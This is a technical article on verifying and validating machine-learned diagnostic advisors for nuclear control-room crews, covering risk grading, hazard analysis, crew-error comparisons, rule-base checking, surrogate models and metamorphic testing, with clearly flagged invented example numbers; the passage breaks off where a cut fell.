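# Verifying and Validating Machine-Learned Advisors in Safety-Critical Control Rooms

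## Learned advisors in control rooms and why they are hard to check

A learned advisor is a program that tells the people running a plant or network what is probably going wrong, what will happen next, or what they might do about it. Engineers train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. The operators, or older automatic systems, still open the valves and switch the lines. Researchers and vendors have built learned advisors for nuclear power stations, electricity grids, refineries and air traffic control, where a bad decision can injure people or black out a city. Owners and regulators therefore want good grounds for trusting an advisor before a crew relies on it. Verification and validation is the work of gathering those grounds. The methods engineers have used for decades assume that someone can read a program and see how it gets from inputs to answers, which nobody can do with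 a learned advisor in the way those methods require.

### Alarms, procedures and crews

A control room brings the measurements from a whole plant into one place. In a nuclear power station, that means thousands of pressures, temperatures, flows, levels and radiation readings. A small crew watches them around the clock. In the United States, the crew typically consists of a licensed supervisor, two or more reactor operators, and an engineer, called the shift technical advisor, who gives a second opinion on what is happening. An alarm goes off when a reading crosses a set limit. One fault can set off dozens of alarms. For example, a leak in one pipe disturbs pressures and levels in many others.

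The crew then look for the right abnormal operating procedure, a written and approved list of steps for one kind of disturbance. Each procedure has entry conditions, the readings that should hold before the crew start it. If the disturbance gets worse, automatic protection shuts the reactor down, which operators call a trip. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, point out that large reactors have so many of these procedures that it is hard to pick the correct one under time pressure, and that today's displays mostly show alarms and raw data, leaving operators to work out the plant's state themselves. They take four stages of operator work from ATHEANA, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for analysing human error, and list the mistakes people make at each stage and the information that might prevent them.

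| Stage of the crew's work | What can go wrong | What an advisor could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and detection | Missing a critical alarm among many; believing a faulty sensor | Whether a procedure's entry conditions hold; whether each signal is sound |
| Situation assessment | Mistaking the cause of the event | Diagnoses, with reasons |
| Response planning | Misjudging the time available | Time left before a trip; forecasts of key readings |
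| Response implementation | Skipping a step; a wrong or late operation | Support in carrying out the procedure |

### What the advice can be

Linnosmaa, Tikka and colleagues sort data analysis into four types in *Machine learning in safety critical industry domains*, a 2020 report from the Finnish research centre VTT. Analysis can describe what happened, diagnose why, predict what comes next, or prescribe what to do. They say the potential value rises in that order, as do the skill and effort an organisation needs to realise it.

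All four levels have control-room examples. In 2019 NATS, the British air navigation company, was trialling a system at Heathrow that uses camera images to detect when a landed aircraft has cleared the runway and alerts tower controllers. It is intended for days when low cloud hides the runway from the tower. This is an example of description, since controllers can see the same thing for themselves in clear weather. Cho and Lee's prototype for a nuclear control room is a diagnostic advisor. A yellow panel shows the most likely abnormal state with its procedure number, and an operator who selects it sees the other candidates with a confidence level for each. Further displays show the readings behind the diagnosis, the state of the procedure's entry conditions, the time left before a trip and a check for faulty instruments. Cho and Lee only designed and built the interface, so it is not yet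 known whether crews diagnose better with it.

In 2025 Honeywell announced a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas of a program that predicts alarms and warns operators some minutes before they sound. RTE, which runs the French high-voltage grid, has since 2019 organised competitions in which entrants train software to choose switching actions that keep a simulated grid from overloading. The software acts directly on the simulation, but RTE is interested in an assistant that would propose such actions to a human dispatcher. One edition also rewarded entries for raising an alarm when they were about to fail.

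Procedure selection is hard to place on the VTT scale. An advisor that displays a procedure number has formally made only a diagnosis, but a crew that accepts the number will start carrying out the procedure's actions. It is therefore safer to treat a named procedure as a recommendation to act when checking the advisor.

### An invented advisor to work with

The advisor used as an example from here on is invented, and its numbers are only illustrative. It is a neural network (a kind of program explained below) that reads 40 signals from a reactor, ranks 12 abnormal events by how well each fits the readings, and gives the procedure for the top-ranked event. It can also return "unknown".

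Two of its 12 events will come up often. In a steam generator tube leak, radioactive water from the reactor side seeps into the clean steam that drives the turbine. In a letdown line leak, the same water escapes from a pipe that carries it off for cleaning. Both lower the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. But a monitor on the exhaust from the turbine's condenser detects the radiation from a tube leak, while a monitor in a neighbouring building detects it from a letdown line leak. The two leaks also require different procedures, so a crew that confuses them loses time and may isolate the wrong equipment.

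The advisor's operating domain is the set of plant states, equipment line-ups, sensor conditions and events for which its makers claim it works. The domain might cover full-power operation with all pumps available but not start-up after refuelling. A demand is one occasion when the crew need the advisor's answer, such as a real leak.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it does what its users need in its real setting. Suppose the requirements for the example advisor include an answer within five seconds and a correct first choice on 95% of a fixed set of recorded events. Testing the advisor against these requirements is verification. The advisor could pass and still fail validation, because the recorded events may not resemble those at this plant, or because the answer appears on a screen that nobody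 looks at during an emergency.

The Electric Power Research Institute's *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications*, a report from the late 1980s, defines verification and validation a little differently. Verification concerns internal correctness, which means finding the errors builders make when they turn their original plan into a detailed design and then into code. Validation concerns external correctness, which means producing the right output in a realistic environment. This definition of verification assumes that the original plan specified how the program should reach its conclusions, but the plan for a learned advisor does not include that.

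### How the example advisor gets its rules

The example advisor is a classifier, a program that sorts each set of readings into one of a fixed number of categories, here the 12 events. Engineers usually build a classifier by supervised learning, and Linnosmaa and colleagues describe the steps. The engineers collect records from the plant's history, a simulator or both. They label each record with the event that produced it, which is often one of the most demanding parts of the job. Then they train the program on some of the records and use the rest to measure how often it is right. Safety systems fail very rarely, so the plant's history contains few failures or none, and engineers have to add simulated ones.

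Inside, a neural network is arithmetic. It consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit in the first layer takes the 40 readings, multiplies each by its own number (a weight), adds the results together with one further number, and passes the total on if it is positive or passes on zero if it is not:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + b)

The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first. The last layer produces 12 totals, z₁ to z₁₂, and a formula turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

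pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₂))

Suppose the example advisor has two middle layers of 64 units each. It then has 40 × 64 + 64 numbers in the first layer, 64 × 64 + 64 in the second and 64 × 12 + 12 in the last. The total is 7,564, which is tiny by current standards.

Before training, these numbers are random and so is the advice. Training runs the network on one labelled record after another and computes a penalty each time, commonly −ln(p), where p is the score the network gave to the correct event. The penalty is 1.61 for a score of 0.2 and 0.11 for a score of 0.9. An algorithm calculates whether to raise or lower each of the 7,564 numbers to reduce the penalty, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting numbers give low penalties on the training records, but no person chose any of them.

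During a tube leak, the trained network might produce a score of 0.81 for that event and 0.11 for the letdown leak. If the designers set a threshold of 0.7, the advisor names the tube leak procedure. If the scores were 0.45 and 0.40, it would answer "unknown". Training does not guarantee that a score of 0.81 means an 81% chance of being right, especially for readings unlike the training records.

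### Where the usual route breaks

A conventional program for the same job might have this written requirement: if pressurizer level falls faster than a stated rate and the condenser exhaust monitor reads above a stated limit, display the tube leak procedure. A programmer turns this into a single conditional statement. A reviewer checks that the signals, the limits and the "and" in the statement match the requirement. A tester then tries the four combinations of the two conditions, along with readings just above and just below each limit, and takes the expected answer for every test from the requirement.

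The example advisor's requirement, "Identify a steam generator tube leak", does not settle which combinations of 40 readings count as a leak. Nobody could write them all out, which is the reason for using a learned system. The labelled records supply the missing part. If the simulator produced 500 tube leaks, those 500 are, in effect, most of the definition. Suppose the condenser exhaust monitor was working in every one of them. If a real leak then coincides with a dead monitor, the advisor's inputs show a falling level and no radiation in the exhaust, and it may well rank the letdown leak first. The engineers can't point to a requirement that the program broke. The gap was in the data, and the people who approved the requirements probably never checked the data for such gaps.

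Cho and Lee list three barriers to using diagnostic models in real plants: unpredictable behaviour in scenarios outside the training data, sensitivity to odd signals from faulty instruments, and weaker performance where the simulator and the plant differ. In each case, the model faces conditions that its training data left out or misrepresented.

The next step is to review the code. The part that runs the network is perhaps twenty lines of multiplication and addition, and a reviewer can confirm that it does the arithmetic correctly. But the same lines could run a network trained for an unrelated task, such as sorting photographs. Everything specific to the reactor is in the 7,564 numbers. If one weight is −0.0417, a reviewer cannot tell whether it should be −0.0417 or +0.2, because no sentence in the requirements corresponds to it. In the last layer, 65 of the numbers are used for the tube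 leak alone, but they only combine the outputs of the middle layers, which all 12 events share.

That leaves testing, but testing a conventional program relies on the code review. The conventional program's plant also has 40 signals, and the tester could ignore 38 of them because the review showed that the program used only two. The example advisor uses all 40. Dividing each signal into just ten levels gives 10⁴⁰ combinations. Physics rules out the great majority, but no test programme comes close to covering the rest. The tester also has to get the expected answer from a simulator or an experienced operator instead of the requirement, and neither may be reliable for an unusual combination of faults. When a test fails, there is no faulty line of code to repair. The engineers add records and retrain the advisor, which changes all 7,564 numbers, including those behind the answers that were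 right.

Ordinary control software is also hard to check. Large programs run to many thousands of lines, reviewers miss errors, and nobody tests the programs exhaustively. It still differs from a learned advisor, because a reviewer who finds a wrong limit in ordinary code knows what is wrong and can say what should be there instead.

Networks are less opaque than they were. Linnosmaa and colleagues wrote in 2020 that modern tools could interpret many aspects of the old "black box" models. Such tools can show, for instance, that the condenser exhaust monitor contributed most to a particular diagnosis, which an operator can use. But a reviewer needs grounds to expect good answers on future demands, and an explanation of one past answer is weak evidence for that.

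Engineers could choose a more readable kind of model, but it might be less accurate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, with deep neural networks among the most accurate and least explainable methods and decision trees among the most explainable and least accurate. The report covers the maintenance of cooling-water equipment, so the size of the accuracy loss in a control room is unknown. A decision tree is a branching series of questions (is the level falling? is the exhaust monitor high?), and a reviewer can read one and strike out a branch that makes no physical sense. This would solve only part of the problem, because the tree also gets its questions from the training records. If no record includes a dead monitor,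 the tree has no branch for one, though a reviewer has a chance of noticing the omission.

### Expert systems had rules that people could read

The nuclear industry's computer advisors in the 1980s and 1990s were usually expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. A rule for the tube leak might have been "if pressurizer level is falling and condenser exhaust radiation is high, suspect a steam generator tube leak." An engineer who had never programmed could review each rule with an operator, and a program could check the rules for contradictions.

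Expert systems were still hard to approve. According to the Electric Power Research Institute, few were in operational use at the time, particularly in critical applications such as nuclear power, and the techniques for checking them were even newer. Rules that look sensible individually can produce bad results together, and specialists forget to mention what they do without thinking. But the institute's definition of verification presupposes a plan, and the rule list was that kind of plan. It recorded how the program should reason, so a reviewer could compare the program with it. Learned advisors can pick up patterns that no specialist could have written as a rule, but they come with no such list for a reviewer to check them against.

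### What plants use in 2026

American nuclear plants took up AI quickly in 2026, mostly for paperwork. In October, *IEEE Spectrum* reported that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted (excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026). One product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon developed with industry groups. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported its launch across the fleet in August. Another comes from Nuclearn, a start-up that claims more than 65 US partners. Both use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Staff use Nuclearn's tools to search records, prepare regulatory filings and find out how a plant solved a similar problem before, such as cracked pavement or a reactor fault.

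*IEEE Spectrum* added that the Nuclearn and NIVA models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". In World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, Atomic Canyon says that NIVA "moves AI in nuclear from pilot testing into everyday operational use". Both statements can be true if "operational" means that staff use the product in their daily work. NIVA launched with one assistant that answers questions from industry guidance and another that searches past operating experience. This followed a six-month pilot whose participants included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. A troubleshooting assistant is to follow, with a pilot planned for later in 2026. It would help staff diagnose faults, even if they work outside the control room, so it may bring NIVA closer to plant operations.

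*IEEE Spectrum*'s remark does not apply to all AI in American reactors. Cipher News' *Nuclear AI* relays an Energy Department statement that tools from Blue Wave AI Labs, deployed at two Constellation plants, save millions of dollars per reactor per year. One Blue Wave product forecasts thermal limits, which restrict how hard the fuel can be run, in boiling water reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency gave the product an innovation award in 2025. Its forecasts bear on how a plant runs its core, so they are much closer to operations than a document search is. The product counts as a learned advisor if control-room operators see its forecasts and act on them, but as an engineering tool if only the fuel planners do.

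Diagnostic advice for the control room itself is at an earlier stage. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined their diagnostic program PRO-AID with generative AI to give operators its findings in plain language. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes this work as research. Cho and Lee designed their display to run inside a commercial plant's control system, but they expect acceptance of such diagnosis to be a long-term effort, with trust built in small steps.

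Grid dispatchers have already worked for years with wind and solar forecasts that come partly from machine learning. They find out within hours how accurate a forecast was, and after a year they have thousands of forecasts to compare with what happened. But a reactor crew may go a whole career without a steam generator tube leak, so a diagnostic advisor could be in use there for decades and build up almost no comparable record of its accuracy.

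## What the advisor may do and what a wrong answer costs

Experience in service builds up too slowly to show how reliable a diagnostic advisor needs to be, so engineers must set the required level of assurance before testing. They base it on what the advisor may do and what would happen if it were wrong.

What an advisor may do and the consequences of a wrong answer vary a great deal. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) on trial discussions with industry, describes two projects that use image-reading programs. In one, the program would watch drops of radioactive sludge, judge how runny the sludge is and advise an operator how far to fill a storage skip. Qualified staff would make the final decision on each skip, and the preliminary target is a correct judgement on at least two drops in every three. In the other, the program would inspect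 X-ray images of welds, and a radiographer would look at only a sample of those it cleared. The target is a 90% chance of detecting a serious defect, shown with 95% confidence.

### Grading by autonomy

The safety consultancy Adelard has proposed two grading tables for nuclear plants in its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the UK regulator commissioned. One table grades a system by its autonomy, meaning how much it can do without a person's approval. The descriptions below come from its companion report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also by Adelard.

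| Level of autonomy | What the system does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information that operators interpret for themselves | Low |
| Advice | Suggests a conclusion or action, which operators must actively accept | Low |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within set limits, such as moving one actuator; operators can veto them | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out complex actions across several systems, with little oversight | High |

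The example advisor gives advice, so its grade is low. But Adelard also warns that an advisory system could pose a high risk if it can mislead operators about critical plant operations. Picking the right procedure during a leak is surely one of those operations.

The two statements are compatible because the grades are relative. An advisor is less dangerous than a system that controls the same equipment directly, because a person decides whether to act on the advice. But the absolute risk may still be high, and the person reduces it only by catching the advisor's mistakes. Adelard doubts that operators will always have the time, experience and knowledge to do so, particularly where a plant has bought the system to increase throughput or to employ less skilled staff. It is odd that information and advice get the same grade, since operators can usually check information against another source,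 while the reasons behind advice are much harder to check.

A crew's ability to catch a wrong answer depends as much on time as on skill. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), sorts systems by autonomy and by the significance of failure. Where autonomy is low and failure is serious, people can verify the output before acting on it, and the regulators want a robust process for doing so. Where both are high, people may be unable to verify the output in a reasonable time. An advisor with nominally low autonomy can still leave its crew too little time to check its advice. If the reactor will trip in four minutes and checking the diagnosis takes six, the crew must either act on unchecked advice or ignore it.

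### Grading by consequence and detectability

Adelard's other table deals with this better because it combines a failure's effect on the plant's safety functions with the chance that anyone would notice the failure.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

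A failure is detectable if ordinary monitoring equipment would easily catch it or if it would be obvious to a person, at the time or soon afterwards. It is undetectable if a person would need deep analysis to find it, or if the advisor's answer is wrong but plausible. Undetectable failures would probably go unnoticed until other parts of the plant were affected.

Suppose the example advisor mistakes a tube leak for a letdown line leak. The answer is plausible because the pressurizer level falls in either event. If automatic protection would deal with the consequences whatever the crew did, the impact might be minor and the grade medium. If the plant's safety case relies on the crew isolating the leaking steam generator by hand within a set time, the impact is significant and the same software gets a high grade. An owner who wants to claim "no impact" because the advisor isn't connected to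 the safety equipment would have to show that its advice can't affect that equipment through the operators' actions either.

The two tables come with no rule for combining them. It is safer to base the grade on consequence and detectability, and to use autonomy only for comparing designs. Adelard's timetable supports this, since it leaves AI systems in control rooms to the last of three research phases. The grades are also coarse. Adelard left out how often failures occur because frequency is hard to estimate, especially for inputs unlike the training data, and because retraining can change it.

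### Tracing a wrong answer to a wrong action

An advisor can fail in at least five ways, and each can lead the crew to do something different.

| Failure | Example | What the crew might do |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong answer | The advisor reports a stopped pump that is visibly running | Reject the advice and diagnose unaided, having lost some time |
| Missing answer | It returns "unknown" for a tube leak it should recognise | Assume that nothing serious is wrong and start the procedure late |
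| Late answer | It names the tube leak after the crew have started the letdown leak procedure | Carry on with the wrong procedure, or switch halfway and miss a step |
| Plausible but wrong answer | It names the letdown leak during a tube leak | Isolate the letdown line while the tube goes on leaking |
| Nuisance advice | It reports a leak whenever operators change the reactor's power | Stop reading the panel and miss a genuine leak |

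Psychologists who study automation call acting on wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because no prompt came an error of omission. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways that people who use alerting tools come to make errors of omission. False prompts can harm performance even when operators do not believe them, because dismissing each one takes time and attention and can leave the operator's own search of the readings unfinished. People may then do worse with the tool even when its advice is correct. Making a tool more sensitive, so that it misses less, usually produces more false prompts.

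Hazard analysis is a way to work out how a fault in one part of a system could cause harm and what might stop it. Adelard describes four stages, in which analysts define what the system includes, model it from several viewpoints, challenge each link in the models, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable and when to repeat the analysis. They challenge a link by applying guidewords such as "more", "less" or "other" and asking what would follow. For the example advisor, the system should include everything from the sensors to the operator's hand on the valve, because an analysis that stopped at the display would leave out the part where the harm happens.

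Applied to the link between the advisor and its display, the guideword "other" means that the display shows an event other than the real one. For example, the dead exhaust monitor described earlier could hide the radiation from a tube leak. The advisor then scores a letdown leak at 0.78, above its threshold, and displays the procedure for that leak. An operator confirms that the level is falling, the supervisor agrees with the diagnosis, and the crew isolate the letdown line. The level keeps falling, and radioactive water keeps entering the steam.

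The crew could have caught the wrong diagnosis, because a real letdown leak would have raised the radiation reading in the neighbouring building, and that reading was normal. The analysts can therefore require the panel to show, next to the diagnosis, any expected symptom that is absent. If trials showed that crews notice the missing symptom in time, this failure would become detectable, and the grade for a significant impact would drop from high to medium.

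Adelard cautions that nobody can claim to have found every hazard of a trained model, because nobody can say how the model responds to every input. The example advisor's possible mistakes, however, are few enough to list. It can give 13 answers, counting "unknown", to each of 12 events. Of these 156 combinations, 12 are correct, 12 are "unknown" and 132 name the wrong event. In another 12 cases, the advisor names an event when nothing is wrong. Analysts and operators can consider what a crew would do in each case without knowing which readings would produce it. Many mistakes will turn out harmless, for example because the wrong procedure starts with the same steps as the right one. Analysts can't learn from this exercise how often each mistake would occur, and they have to analyse timing separately.

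### Writing down the operating domain

The makers also have to write down the operating domain. Adelard calls it the "operational design domain", a term familiar from self-driving vehicles. For the example advisor, it might look like this, again with invented limits.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plant state | 90–100% power, changing by at most 1% a minute | Start-up, shutdown and refuelling |
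| Equipment line-up | All reactor coolant pumps running; normal letdown path in use | Any of those pumps out of service |
| Sensors | All 40 signals valid | Any failed or frozen signal |
| Events | The 12 named events, one at a time | Any other event, or two at once |
| Timing | From 30 seconds after the first alarm until a trip | After a trip |

A simple program can check the power level and the pumps. Sensors are harder to check, because a monitor that has frozen at a normal reading looks healthy. The limit on events can't be checked in advance, because the crew are still trying to find out whether there is one fault or two. The hazard analysis therefore has to assume that the advisor will sometimes display confident advice during an event outside its domain.

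Limits alone also don't show where the evidence is thin. A trained model tends to do better on conditions that appear often in its training data, so Adelard wants the description to include how the inputs are distributed. Suppose 480 of the example advisor's 500 simulated tube leaks were at full power and 20 at lower power. The table above treats both conditions as equally covered, so a reviewer should see those counts next to the limits.

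Makers can narrow the domain until they have good evidence for all of it, but this makes the advisor less useful. Excluding every case with a failed sensor would remove the dead-monitor case from the claim. It would also leave the crew without the advisor when their instruments are most likely to mislead them.

### Comparing the crew with and without the advisor

Adelard says an owner can argue that the plant can tolerate a possible failure, that something else will prevent the harm, or that the system removes more risk than it adds. An owner cannot use the first argument for a wrong diagnosis that could lead a crew to isolate the wrong equipment. The second depends on monitors and operators, who will miss some errors. That leaves the third, which calls for a comparison with the crew working alone. ONR also expects owners to compare an AI system with the alternatives, though it concedes that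 there is often little real-world data for the comparison.

Some invented numbers show how the comparison works. A plant has two abnormal events a year, and its crews, working alone, misdiagnose 1% of them. That makes 0.02 errors a year, or one in 50 years. With the advisor, the expected number is

errors per year = N × [(1 − w) × a + w × f]

where N is the number of events a year, w is the share in which the advisor is wrong, a is the crews' error rate when it is right, and f is the share of wrong answers that crews follow. Let the advisor be wrong in 2% of events, and let crews err in 0.3% of events when it is right and follow it in 20% when it is wrong. The result is 2 × (0.98 × 0.003 + 0.02 × 0.20), about 0.014 errors a year.

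| | Errors per year | One error in about |
|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 0.020 | 50 years |
| Crews follow 20% of wrong answers | 0.014 | 72 years |
| Crews follow 35% | 0.020 | 50 years |
| Crews follow 60% | 0.030 | 33 years |

The advisor is right 98% of the time in every row that includes it. Whether it makes the plant safer depends on how often crews follow its wrong answers, which no test of the software alone can measure. Trials with operators, discussed later, give some real rates. The advisor breaks even when crews follow about 35% of its wrong answers ((0.01 − 0.98 × 0.003) / 0.02), and this threshold changes quickly with the advisor's accuracy. An advisor that was wrong in 5% of events would do harm once crews followed more than 14% of its wrong answers. One that was wrong in fewer than about 0.7% of events would help even if crews followed every wrong answer.

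The improvement from 0.020 to 0.014 errors a year is also a net figure. Crews make far fewer errors in the events that the advisor gets right, but more in the events it gets wrong: 0.008 a year, compared with 0.0004 if they had worked alone at their usual 1% error rate. If a misdiagnosis in those events did twice as much damage as one elsewhere, the plant would be slightly worse off with the advisor.

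Crews would probably also do worse than usual in those events, because an advisor will tend to fail on strange combinations of readings, which confuse people too. Suppose crews alone would misdiagnose 10% of the events that the advisor gets wrong, with their overall rate still 1%. Some crews who reject the bad advice will then make their own mistakes, and the total rises to about 0.017. The advisor still helps, but about half as much.

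A single average for f could also mislead. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Earlier studies had found that it helped on average or made no difference. Their analysis indicated that it reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others. Similarly, if crews at a plant follow 20% of wrong answers overall, f could still be well above the break-even point for particular events or crews.

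Engineers can make the advisor give fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, by raising the score at which it gives a name instead of "unknown". Suppose a higher threshold turns half of the wrong answers into "unknown", along with eight correct answers in every 100 events. Crews would then work alone in 9% of events. At their usual error rate of 1%, the total falls from 0.014 to about 0.011 errors a year, so the higher threshold is better even though it removes eight correct answers for each wrong one. But if those were difficult events, in which crews alone err 3% of the time, the total would be about 0.015 and the lower threshold would be better. To choose the threshold, engineers therefore need to know how well crews working alone handle the events that are hardest for the advisor.

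## Testing for consistency and completeness

The comparison of crews with and without the advisor took the advisor's error rate as given. Before estimating that rate, testers can test the advisor for consistency and completeness. An advisor is consistent if its answers never contradict one another or the known physics of the plant. It is complete if it has a suitable answer for every situation in the operating domain, counting "unknown" as suitable where that is the right answer. The builders of expert systems could define both properties exactly because they could state them in terms of rules.

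### Checking a list of rules

*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) defines the anomalies that a program can find by examining the logic of a rule base. The definitions below paraphrase the paper's, and the plant examples are invented.

| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting rules | Some possible set of inputs leads to conclusions that cannot be true together | The program diagnoses two leaks when only one can be present |
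| Redundant rule | Removing the rule never changes a final conclusion | A shortcut rule repeats what a chain of other rules already establishes |
| Subsumed rule | Another rule reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions | A tube leak rule also requires the turbine to be running, and a second rule omits that condition |
| Circular rules | A chain of rules leads back to its own starting condition | A leak implies a falling level, and a falling level implies a leak |
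| Missing rule | Some possible set of inputs leads to no final conclusion | The level falls and no rule applies |

Two rules are enough to produce a conflict and a gap. Rule 1 diagnoses a steam generator tube leak if the pressurizer level is falling and the condenser exhaust monitor reads high. Rule 2 diagnoses a letdown line leak if the level is falling and the monitor in the neighbouring building reads high. When the level is falling, each monitor may or may not read high, which gives four combinations.

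| Exhaust monitor | Building monitor | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | Rule 1 | Tube leak |
| Normal | High | Rule 2 | Letdown line leak |
| High | High | Both | Conflict |
| Normal | Normal | Neither | Gap |

The gap in the last row includes the case of a tube leak with a dead exhaust monitor, which the example advisor's training records did not include. A simple program finds this gap by listing the combinations.

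The conflict takes more judgement. The program reports it only if an expert has declared that the two leaks can't occur together. In a plant where they can, the double diagnosis might be correct. Preece and colleagues therefore call anomalies symptoms of probable errors. A subsumed rule may be harmless, or its extra condition may have been written by mistake in place of one that the plant needs.

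Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, noted that early checking tools could detect a contradiction between two rules with similar conditions and directly opposite conclusions, but not one that emerged from a chain of rules. Later tools traced every conclusion back to the inputs behind it, but this could be slow. Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, reports that one of them, KB-Reducer, needed ten hours of computing to check 570 rules. Another, COVER, searched for missing rules only among combinations of data that existing rules already linked, so it could overlook a gap involving two signals that no rule had linked.

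### The 1995 experiment on finding faults

In the early 1990s, the American nuclear industry and its regulator paid for a large study of how to check expert systems. The survey volume of the Electric Power Research Institute's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* found that builders who did any checking usually waited until the program was finished, then tested it on cases they had not chosen systematically. The project's user's manual lists 153 techniques for checking conventional software. According to the institute, these techniques suited every part of an expert system except the knowledge base, which holds the rules.

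Volume 4, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1995 as NUREG/CR-6316, describes an experiment on how to check that part. The contractor, SAIC, brought together 20 people from three nuclear utilities, the regulator's training centre, a university, SAIC itself and another engineering company. Over three days they looked for faults in two real nuclear expert systems. Ten worked on a program that tracked emergency operating procedures for a boiling water reactor, and the other ten on a program that assessed the safety of a pressurized water reactor.

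Everyone learned four checking methods and used them in sequence. Some methods involved grouping the requirements or tracing each one to the rules that implemented it, and others involved inspecting the rules directly for various kinds of error. Half of each group worked only by hand, while the other half also received results from two automated tools. VERITE was a real tool, an enhanced version of COVER. MetaCheck simulated a more capable tool that nobody had yet built, so the researchers prepared its results themselves. The Electric Power Research Institute says these results drew on additional engineering information about the two systems.

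SAIC had seeded both systems with known faults, so it could count how many each group found. Preece, in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, gives the results:

- Groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults as groups without one.
- They took 18% less time and reported half as many false faults.
- Groups using VERITE found 59% of the seeded faults, and groups using MetaCheck found 69%.

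This is good evidence that people should not check rules by eye alone, though only five people worked in each combination of system and condition. The results are less encouraging about how much checking can achieve, because engineers with the better tool still missed 31% of the faults, even though they could read every rule in the programs. That tool also did not exist. Its advantage probably came from the extra engineering information, since a checker can't work out from logic alone which readings make physical sense.

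*Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, compared inspecting a program's rules with running the program on test cases. The program had 207 rules and advised operators on satellite batteries. The researchers seeded about 25 faults in each of three versions and applied a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a tool that generated test cases. According to Preece's summary, the consistency checker found at least 35% of the faults in every version, and each of the other two tools found at least 27%. Together the three found at least 61%. Fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, so dropping any of the three would have left many faults undiscovered.

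### Getting rules back out of a network

The example advisor has no faults under a literal reading of the rule-base definitions. It gives exactly one of 13 answers for any set of 40 readings, so it never gives two at once and never fails to answer. It has no circular rules because its arithmetic runs once, from the first layer to the last. But where the rule table has a gap, when the level is falling and both monitors read normal, the advisor still gives an answer. That answer may be wrong, and checking the logic will not reveal the error.

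Engineers can try to recover a list of rules from the network. They usually run the network on many sets of readings, record its answers, and train a decision tree to reproduce them. This simpler model is called a surrogate model, and each path through the tree can be written as an if-then rule. Other rule extraction methods use the network's internal weights and units.

The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network:

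fidelity = inputs on which tree and network agree / all inputs compared

Accuracy compares answers with the true event, whereas fidelity compares the surrogate's answers with the network's. A surrogate that copies all the network's answers, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity, which is what a reviewer wants from it. Engineers should measure fidelity on inputs they did not use to train the tree, since a large enough tree can memorise the network's answers to its training inputs.

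High overall fidelity can hide a serious fault in the network. Suppose the tree agrees with the example advisor on 9,700 of 10,000 simulated records, a fidelity of 97%. It identifies a letdown line leak if the building monitor reads high and a tube leak otherwise, a rule that a reviewer would find sensible. But 100 of the records are tube leaks with a dead exhaust monitor, and the network identifies all of them as letdown line leaks. The tree gets them right because the building monitor reads normal. Fidelity on those 100 records is zero, but they lower the overall figure by only one percentage point. The reviewer therefore approves a rule that the network does not follow, and in these cases the network tells the crew the wrong leak.

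If the 10,000 records had included no dead monitors, the disagreement would not have lowered the fidelity figure. Signals that move together cause a similar problem. The network may rely on a pressure and the tree on a temperature that rises with it, so the network and the tree will agree until one of the sensors fails. A larger tree usually has higher fidelity but is harder to read.

Extracted rules are still useful as predictions about the network. This tree implies that the exhaust monitor has no influence on the choice between the two leaks. An engineer can take a recorded tube leak, change only that monitor's reading, and run the network again. If the diagnosis changes, the tree has misdescribed the network. (How explanations affect crews is a matter for the operator trials discussed later.)

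### Testing consistency by changing the inputs

Changing an input and watching the output is the basis of metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody can easily determine, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recounts. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing software that has learned by trial and error, gives the general form. For a program P and any two inputs x and y:

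if x and y stand in a stated relation, then P(x) and P(y) must stand in a matching relation

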